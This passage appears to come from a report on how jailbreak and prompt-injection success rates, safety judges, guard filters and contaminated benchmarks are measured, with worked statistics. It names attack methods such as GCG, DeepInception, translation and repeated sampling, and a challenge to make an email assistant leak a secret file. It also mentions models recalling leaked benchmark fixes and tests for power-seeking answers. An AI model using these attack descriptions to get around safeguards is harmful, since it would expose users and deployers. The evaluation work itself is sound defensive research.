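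The game supports the claim that imperfect defences stop many people. One defence combined a strong prompt, a text check and a second model as a checker. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each part separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the chatbot's task, got past the combination. The models in the game date from 2024 or earlier, and guarding a password is a narrow task.

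Counting blocked requests can miss other ways a defence makes a model less useful. Pfister and colleagues found that a strong defensive prompt made replies to ordinary questions noticeably shorter, even when the model did not refuse. The measured loss of usefulness also depended on which users they simulated, and most defences looked much worse on 60 legitimate requests written to resemble attacks than on a sample of general ones.

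A defence can also adapt to its attackers. In a simulation based on the game, Pfister and colleagues ended a session after three flagged prompts. With the combined defence, this stopped 75% of the attacks that had escaped every individual check, but it also locked out some users with borderline requests. The rule would be much less effective against attackers who can keep opening new sessions, like those in Jain and colleagues' benchmark. When the defending model in that benchmark could remember earlier attempts, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of contests, compared with 57.4% when it could not.

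## Jailbreak success rates under different counting rules and judges

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal. In 2023 Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of goals against Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, while an established method called GCG succeeded on 31%. They concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures were based on very different numbers of attempts.

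GCG searches for a better prompt over 500 rounds. In this test, it collected one response after the search, which a judge marked as a success or a failure. Its 31% is therefore a one-shot rate, the share of goals on which a single attempt succeeds. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that judging every response would have raised the success rate only modestly, so the 89% is in effect a best-of-392 rate, the share of goals on which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds. A fairer test would try 392 of the prompts that GCG produced during its search and count a goal as a success if any of them worked.

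The original comparison is easier to defend if computation is the attacker's main constraint. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put GCG's usual computation at 256,000 forward passes, or single runs of the network, per goal. A model needs about one forward pass for each token it writes, so 392 responses of 500 tokens take about 196,000. On this crude count, the two methods need about the same amount of computation. But an attacker who uses a commercial chatbot has to send every query to the provider, and 392 queries are much easier to notice than one.

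### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 1%, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%. If every goal had the same *p*, a *p* of only 0.56% would give a best-of-392 rate of 89%. The 89% therefore doesn't show that a single response from Generation Exploitation is more likely to succeed than a single response from GCG.

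In practice, some goals are much easier than others. If *p_g* is the chance of success on goal *g*, the two rates are averages over goals:

$$\text{one-shot}=\mathbb{E}_g\big[p_g\big],\qquad \text{best-of-}K=\mathbb{E}_g\big[1-(1-p_g)^K\big]$$

Models with the same one-shot rate can have very different best-of-*K* rates, as these three imaginary ones do.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
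|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% on a tenth of goals, zero on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% on a hundredth of goals, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With enough attempts, an attacker can get almost anything out of the model in the top row. Repeated attempts gain nothing against the model in the bottom row, and its developer could find the few weak goals by testing each goal once. For a given average one-shot rate, the best-of-*K* rate is highest when all goals are equally hard, so putting that average into the formula gives an upper limit. Raising *K* also moves the score from the typical response towards the worst one, much as raising *q* does on the *q*-norm scale.

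Converting one rate into the other requires results for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments for their analysis because the existing records were not detailed enough.

One of these experiments tested whether the settings in Generation Exploitation make a model more vulnerable. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The team collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others.

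A small increase in the chance of success on goals that otherwise always fail can raise the best-of-49 rate. Suppose that, at a low temperature, a fifth of goals always succeed and the rest never do. If, at a higher temperature, the first group succeeds on 80% of attempts and the second on 5%, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rises from 20% to 94%.

### Repeating the request without a jailbreak

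When an elaborate jailbreak gets 50 attempts, much of its success may come from the number of attempts. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal, but their baseline sent each unchanged request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline had a success rate of 31%, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unchanged requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged successful. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 88% from Chu and colleagues, who used a different judge, but Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most responses. They conclude that anyone who reports a best-of-*K* success rate for a new jailbreak should show that it is higher than the rate from sending the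 unchanged request *K* times.

The 83% is also partly due to the requests, since many of the 160 were not harmful. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something.

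### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make comparing success rates meaningful. The estimands, or the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. The comparison of 89% with 31% fails the first condition, and the harmless requests violate the second.

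Success rates with the same name can measure different things. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works. Others use it for the success rate of the single most successful attack. If two attacks each work on 40 of 100 goals, with no overlap, the "Top-1" rate is 80% under the first definition and 40% under the second.

Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. A model that complies with 90% of requests about adult content and 40% of requests about crime may not be weaker on adult content, because the adult-content requests may have been milder. If both sets were samples of what real users ask, the comparison would show which kind of harmful request the model complies with more often in practice, but still not that the model is inherently weaker in one area.

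Measured success rates also depend on technical details. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with the model's usual system message and fell to 47% without it. Small tests add sampling error. With 75 successes on 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and many papers test fewer than 150 goals.

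### Eight attacks and three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) varied both the counting rule and the judge. It tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), with the same 50 harmful requests for each.

Two of the attacks on Vicuna were tested with different numbers of attempts. One, DeepInception, puts the request inside a fictional story. In the other, a rewriting attack, the target model rewords the request over several rounds.

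| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The revised set-up limited both attacks to five candidate responses per goal, but it also removed four of rewriting's five starting points, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the limit. Rewriting also needs extra calls to reword prompts and check for refusals, so the two attacks still did not use equal compute.

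Extra chances could explain most of both changes, according to the formula for repeated attempts. Five independent searches that each succeed on 16% of goals would together succeed on up to 58%, which is not far from 64%. If every goal had a 32% chance under DeepInception, five responses would have succeeded on about 85%. The measured 66% is lower, as expected when some goals are harder than others.

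Nguyen and colleagues also scored all eight attacks with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third is a larger model, Qwen3 30B, which follows published instructions to check for a refusal and rate how specific and convincing the response is. The table shows averages over the three target models.

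| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first under two of the judges and last under Qwen3. The researchers read the 50 translation responses from Vicuna that the classifier's selection step had picked and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses don't refuse the request, but they don't help an attacker either. Qwen3 gives DeepInception a much higher score than the classifier does, so it is not simply a stricter judge.

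These results are strong evidence that the choice of judge matters, but weak evidence about which attack is best. Nobody had checked Qwen3's accuracy on these responses, and Qwen3 had also written the rewordings for the persuasion attack, which it then ranked first. The judges sometimes scored different responses because each had its own method for choosing among several candidates. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once, and all three target models are small and far behind the best current ones.

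### How judge errors change the rate

Let *a* be the true success rate. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is the sum of the successes it catches and the failures it miscounts:

$$\text{measured rate}=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

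Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet one scores 46% and the other 60%. The counts below fit their example, with 100 responses from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Successes the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Failures it counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
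| Judge's mistakes | 20 | 20 |

The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, but most of its mistakes on model A are missed successes, and most of its mistakes on model B are false alarms. A judge's overall accuracy therefore does not show whether it treats two models alike. Someone who knew both error rates could correct the scores:

$$a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

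For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), and for model B (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30). Both equal 50%.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best-defended models. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time, a judge that flags 90% of real successes and 5% of failures will produce a measured success rate of 5.9%, and about 85% of the successes it counts will be false.

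Judges do treat real models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so which model looks safer depends on the judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses. They report biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even though the four models in the latter comparison all derive from the same one. Since this study compared the judges with each other, it does not show which was right.

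Supporters of automated judges reply that no other method is practical at this scale, and that the judges keep improving as researchers define success more precisely. Beyer and colleagues, who also present this argument, recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

### False positives in best-of-K rates

A judge accurate enough for single responses can be useless for best-of-*K* rates, because each extra attempt is another chance for a false positive. If the judge wrongly counts a fraction *f* of failures as successes, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in *K* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% false positive rate over 50 attempts would make attacks appear to succeed on 39.5% of goals, even if the model never complied. Over 392 attempts, it would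 be 98%.

Missed successes matter less as *K* grows, because an attack that works several times gives the judge several chances to detect a success. Judge error therefore tends to raise best-of-*K* rates. The effect is smaller if the judge's mistakes cluster on a few goals, just as real successes add up more slowly when they cluster.

Checking 100 responses by hand may not be enough to rule this problem out. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 failed attempts, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 50 attempts would produce at least one false success on 78% of goals. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the apparent successes when an attack makes many attempts.

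In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. With a single response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under Qwen3. The researchers read the responses themselves and put the rate at about 42%.

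Keyword matching's 100% was therefore far too high, and some of the responses it counted were incoherent. But most of Qwen3's 50% seems real, although the manual check followed no written criteria. If all 50 requests were equally hard, a 0.7% chance of success per response would produce a best-of-100 rate of about 50%. A test of one response per request would then find no successes about 71% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful responses unlikely without eliminating them.

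### Forecasting rare failures

A deployed model may receive millions of times more requests than its developer could test, so failures too rare to appear in the test can still happen often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate such risks from a small test.

They record more than whether each response was harmful. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful response might have a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the difference is informative. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p_n* and each gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

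$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one failure, though no single query is dangerous.

Usually, much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst query will be as the number of queries grows:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and keep the ten highest.
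2. They convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It means that −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. With natural logarithms, −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more falls of a quarter give 5.2 and 3.9, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

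Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. In most tests they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single forward pass instead of thousands of samples but misses other wordings of the same information. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for theirs.

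Across all settings, the forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. In a smaller test with full sampled responses, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method also worked without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions companies use to adapt a model to a task. They forecast the highest chance, across all these prompts, that the model would choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, or 14 where no prompt in the small test had pushed the chance above 50%. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

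All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but an adaptive attacker's queries would not. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts on at most a few hundred thousand queries, so forecasts for billions of queries remain extrapolations.

The same caution applies when a public test finds no failures. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret file. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the file. If these had been independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, that chance would be below about 0.05%. But after about 500 emails, the assistant noted that it was probably part of a security exercise, and obvious attacks in a batch made it more suspicious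 of the emails that followed. Attackers also learned little from their failures, because the assistant had instructions not to reply. The 0.05% limit therefore does not apply to a fresh assistant that receives one unexpected email.

### Attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now report attack success rates for several numbers of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. VentureBeat reports prompt injection figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The results were very different when the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on.

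| Graphical interface | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| With extra safeguards | not given | 57.1% |

Someone reporting a single success rate for this model could thus give 0%, 17.8% or 78.6%. The rise from 17.8% to 78.6% also shows how much the test cases differed in difficulty. If each attempt had had a 17.8% chance of success on every case, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded on 86% of the cases. But all 200 attempts failed on about a fifth of them.

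Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, covers a 19-scenario test that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview and about 18% against Opus 4.6. The summary describes the rate for Mythos Preview after 100 attempts as still near zero, though it would have been about 10% if every attempt had had the same 0.1% chance. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

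Even cards from the same developer can be hard to compare. According to Digital Applied (2026), the Claude Fable 5 card gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the model is very robust. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, 200 attempts could succeed in between 0.41% and 56% of scenarios, depending on how the successes were spread.

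### Which number of attempts to use

The right *K* is the number of attempts the attacker in the threat model can make. A one-shot rate suits a curious user who asks once and gives up. It also suits a malicious email sent to many people's assistants, if the sender does not revise it. With a 0.1% chance per assistant, an email to 10,000 assistants would compromise about ten. The best-of-10,000 rate would count the attack as a single success whether it compromised one assistant or a thousand.

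A best-of-*K* rate is appropriate when one success is enough to cause harm, as when someone seeks instructions for a weapon. *K* might be ten or twenty for a person typing by hand, but it could be thousands for a program with access to the model. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer is limited only by cost.

Providers can reduce *K* by closing accounts. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is

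$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.05}\approx 17\%$$

which is about the best-of-18 rate. Against a provider that watches accounts this closely, a method that spends more computation on a single strong prompt may therefore be the better choice, even if its best-of-*K* rate is lower.

Since nobody knows exactly how persistent attackers will be, Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate at a range of budgets. A customer who expects attackers to make 20 attempts could read off the rate for 20. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to compare attacks at either a fixed budget or a fixed success rate. They would still accept a test of 50 goals if the difference between two methods is large enough, because bigger tests cost more than many university groups can afford.

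## Safety filters and language models on public and newly written prompts

An attack success rate can also be misleading if developers have already trained on the test's harmful requests. Scores for safety filters, which block suspicious prompts, can have the same problem because developers test filters on public collections of prompts that anyone can use as training data. Evaluators therefore write new prompts and compare the scores. If a filter does much worse on the new prompts, training on the public ones is an obvious possible cause, but new prompts usually differ from old ones in other ways that could also lower the score.

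### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filters on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 were public: 100 plain harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024), 700 prompts from two collections of jailbreaks, and about 500 harmless ones. The other 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggested that filters had overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly because their training data included benchmark prompts, and recommended judging them mainly by how well they generalise.

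Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones were. A filter that approved every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points unrelated to training data. Comparing accuracy on harmful prompts alone is fairer. The last two columns below give estimates of that accuracy, calculated from Young's totals by assuming that each filter did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

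| Filter | Public, all | New, all | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

After adjusting for the mix of prompts, LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop shrinks from 26 points to about three, so nearly all of it came from the mix. Qwen3Guard's drop remains, and it must be more than 50 points even if the assumption about the ten harmless prompts is wrong.

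The new prompts also differ in style. Many of the public prompts are openly harmful, while most of the new ones present the request as business or research. The ten filters' combined error rate was 96.8% on the business prompts and 76.6% on the research prompts. Young concedes that the new prompts may favour styles that their author expected to work. Style matters a great deal even among public prompts. The combined error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% on the categories of JailbreakBench, but 56.9% on jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023, a difference that public availability alone cannot explain.

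Some labels are also debatable. One sample prompt that filters were supposed to block asks what security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). A filter is arguably right to allow this prompt. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators, but annotators can agree on a stricter standard than a filter's developer intended.

The change in ranking is better evidence of overfitting than the size of the drop. Qwen3Guard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B are about equally accurate on harmless prompts (91% and 88%). On harmful ones, Qwen3Guard leads by 8 points on the public set and trails by 14 on the new set. If the new prompts were only harder, both filters should have lost accuracy without changing rank. Some of Qwen3Guard's lead therefore seems specific to the public prompts or others like them. Its training data may have included the test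 prompts, or only many prompts in the same style, much as CLIP's included other drawings. Young accepts that the experiment cannot prove contamination.

A small drop between public and newly written prompts is a poor reason to choose a filter. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked only half of the harmful prompts in either set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. It answered 11.1% of prompts instead of classifying them. A filter that guessed at random would have no drop. A buyer needs to know how a filter performs on the prompts it is likely to receive, with separate figures for harmful and harmless ones. Young still considers Qwen3Guard the best of the ten against known attack patterns.

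### A perfect score and a score of zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger drop. A detector that a security company released in 2024 scored 1.000 on a set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on a set of 200. The measure was F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, with recall *R*, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

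$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Neves and colleagues see this as evidence of memorisation. A language model wrote the 50 prompts and may have reproduced well-known attacks, while the 200 prompts were supposedly new to the detector.

But the two tests measured different tasks, because the sets contain different kinds of prompt. The 50 mix prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The 200 come from JailbreakBench and include 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on the same topics. Despite the benchmark's name, these requests contain no jailbreaks, because researchers are meant to add their own. They contain no prompt injections either. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the company built the detector to find prompt injections, and it does not detect jailbreaks. A plain harmful request is neither, so a detector that ignores all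 100 of them is working as intended.

Chao and colleagues took 45 of the 100 harmful requests from older public sets, so the 200 prompts were not entirely new either. Protect AI also reports an F1 of 95.49% on 20,000 prompts from datasets that it had not used for training. The company ran this test itself, and the prompts may resemble its training data, but memorisation of particular prompts cannot easily explain the result.

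Neves and colleagues describe their scores on this test as the best each model could achieve at any alarm threshold, but the zero cannot be such a score. A detector that flags all 200 prompts has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.667, so no best-threshold score can be lower. The zero presumably comes from a fixed threshold. The team's own detector scored 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything. It had scored 0.92 on the 50 prompts, which the team had also used to tune the detector's threshold.

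The model card supports one part of the contamination argument, because Protect AI's list of training data includes a public jailbreak collection that Young used as a test. This detector was not one of the ten Young tested, but the overlap shows that one team's test set can end up in another's training data.

### Training on the test deliberately

Researchers can directly measure how exposure to a test affects a model's results by training the model on that test. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, did this with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests from early 2024. They had found that jailbreaks worked much less often on some newer models than on older ones, and wanted to know whether this was because the newer models had been trained on HarmBench.

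Researchers put together a new set of harmful goals that overlaps little with HarmBench. They also trained two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench, then ran 13 jailbreak methods on each model. The table gives average attack success rates, where lower means more robust.

| Models | HarmBench | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two after training on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
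| Two newer models (o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The attack success rate on the new goals fell by 26.1 points, almost as much as the 27.9-point fall on HarmBench. It would have stayed near 58.7% if the older models had only learned to recognise HarmBench's requests. Learning to refuse one set of harmful requests apparently helps a model refuse others. Exposure to a safety test can therefore make a model safer as well as raise its score, which is a reason not to treat every exposed model's result as fake.

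The newer models outperformed the older ones by 40.2 points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new goals, so only about four points of the advantage seem specific to HarmBench. The older models did about equally well on both sets, which suggests the new goals were about as hard as HarmBench's. Even after training on HarmBench, the older models were still more vulnerable than the newer ones, especially to some methods. For Qwen2.5-7B, the training cut the success rate of one template-based attack on HarmBench from 87.5% to 6%, but it cut the success rate of an attack spread over several turns of conversation only from 78.5% to 60%.

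Xu and colleagues credit the newer models' robustness mainly to better training data, alignment methods and adversarial testing. The experiment shows only that this amount of HarmBench training was not enough to reproduce that robustness in two small models. Larger models might learn more from the same training.

The published figures also appear to contain a copying error. The results for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench and the retrained Qwen on the new goals are identical for all 13 attacks. If those numbers belong to Mistral, its attack success rate fell by 35 points on HarmBench but only 18 on the new goals, so about half of the drop carried over. If they belong to Qwen, its rate fell by 20 points on HarmBench and 34 on the new goals. The close match between 27.9 and 26.1 is therefore unreliable. Mistral's 18-point drop on the new goals does not depend on the duplicated numbers and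 still suggests that it learned something general.

There are other reasons for caution. Xu and colleagues do not report checking whether the retrained models still answered harmless requests, and a model could improve on both sets by refusing almost everything. Qwen2.5 came out after HarmBench, so it may have been trained on some of HarmBench's prompts. The comparison also uses two of the most robust newer models. Two others, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, had attack success rates of about 61% on the new goals, no better than those of the older models.

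### School maths as an earlier case

Researchers had already investigated contamination in GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models were solving more than 95% of them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked such scores much as Recht and colleagues had checked ImageNet. They hired people to write GSM1k, a similar test of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models.

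The team matched the two tests on the estimated number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. Other people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. Two models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both tests, but models that old can solve so few of these problems that they are a weak control.

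Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the largest drops in the study were about 8 points. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, but this accounted for only about 36% of the variation in how models ranked. Memorising the test items is therefore probably one of several causes of the drops.

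Even the models with clear drops had learned some maths. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. It seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8k out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers.

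Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing problems instead of writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers, producing 50 versions of the test. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the altered versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation and argued that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning formally.

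If each model had an even chance of doing better on the originals, and the models' results were independent, 21 or more of the 25 would do so only about once in 2,200 tries. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered ones, most models would do better on them even if they had seen neither set before.

Chance alone could also produce the spread between versions. One model's best and worst versions differed by about 15 points, although only names and numbers had changed. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions each will typically differ by about 18 points. The spread does show that a model could solve a problem with one set of numbers and fail with another, but the model's average accuracy already implied that.

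Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to each problem a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. This was a serious weakness in the models of 2024, but it is weak evidence of contamination, because adding a misleading detail changes the kind of problem. A model that had never trained on GSM8k might have made the same errors. Newer models have long since surpassed all the models in these results.

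### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Leaked answers and faulty tests both affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description and the project's code, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and urged other developers to stop too. Epoch AI, which tracks models' results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

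OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older one, and three experts reviewed each problem. For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name that was not in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

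The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. The 362 problems outside the audit may include more faulty ones.

To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's text, for at least some problems. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, a second model checked the strongest cases to see whether it had. The test shows that leaks had occurred, but it doesn't measure how many points they added to any model's score.

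Leaks do the most harm when the tests are faulty. If a test requires an arbitrary function name, even a capable programmer who has never seen the original fix cannot guess it, but a model that has memorized the fix can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used knowledge of a later release of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may not have relied on memory, but a rise of that size could come from better recall as easily as from better programming.

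OpenAI recommended another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a temporary replacement. The same search for leaks found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

An evaluator can separate these causes by comparing an exposed model with one that has never seen the old items. Let *e_m* be the number of points that model *m* gains on the old items from having seen them, and let *d* be the number of points by which the new items are harder, whether because of their content or their style. Then

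$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(m)-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(m)=e_m+d$$

For the unexposed model, *e_m* is zero, so the gap equals *d*. Subtracting this gap from the exposed model's gap gives the effect of exposure. Four points of the newer models' advantage seem specific to HarmBench and are an estimate of this effect, although the older models may also have had some exposure.

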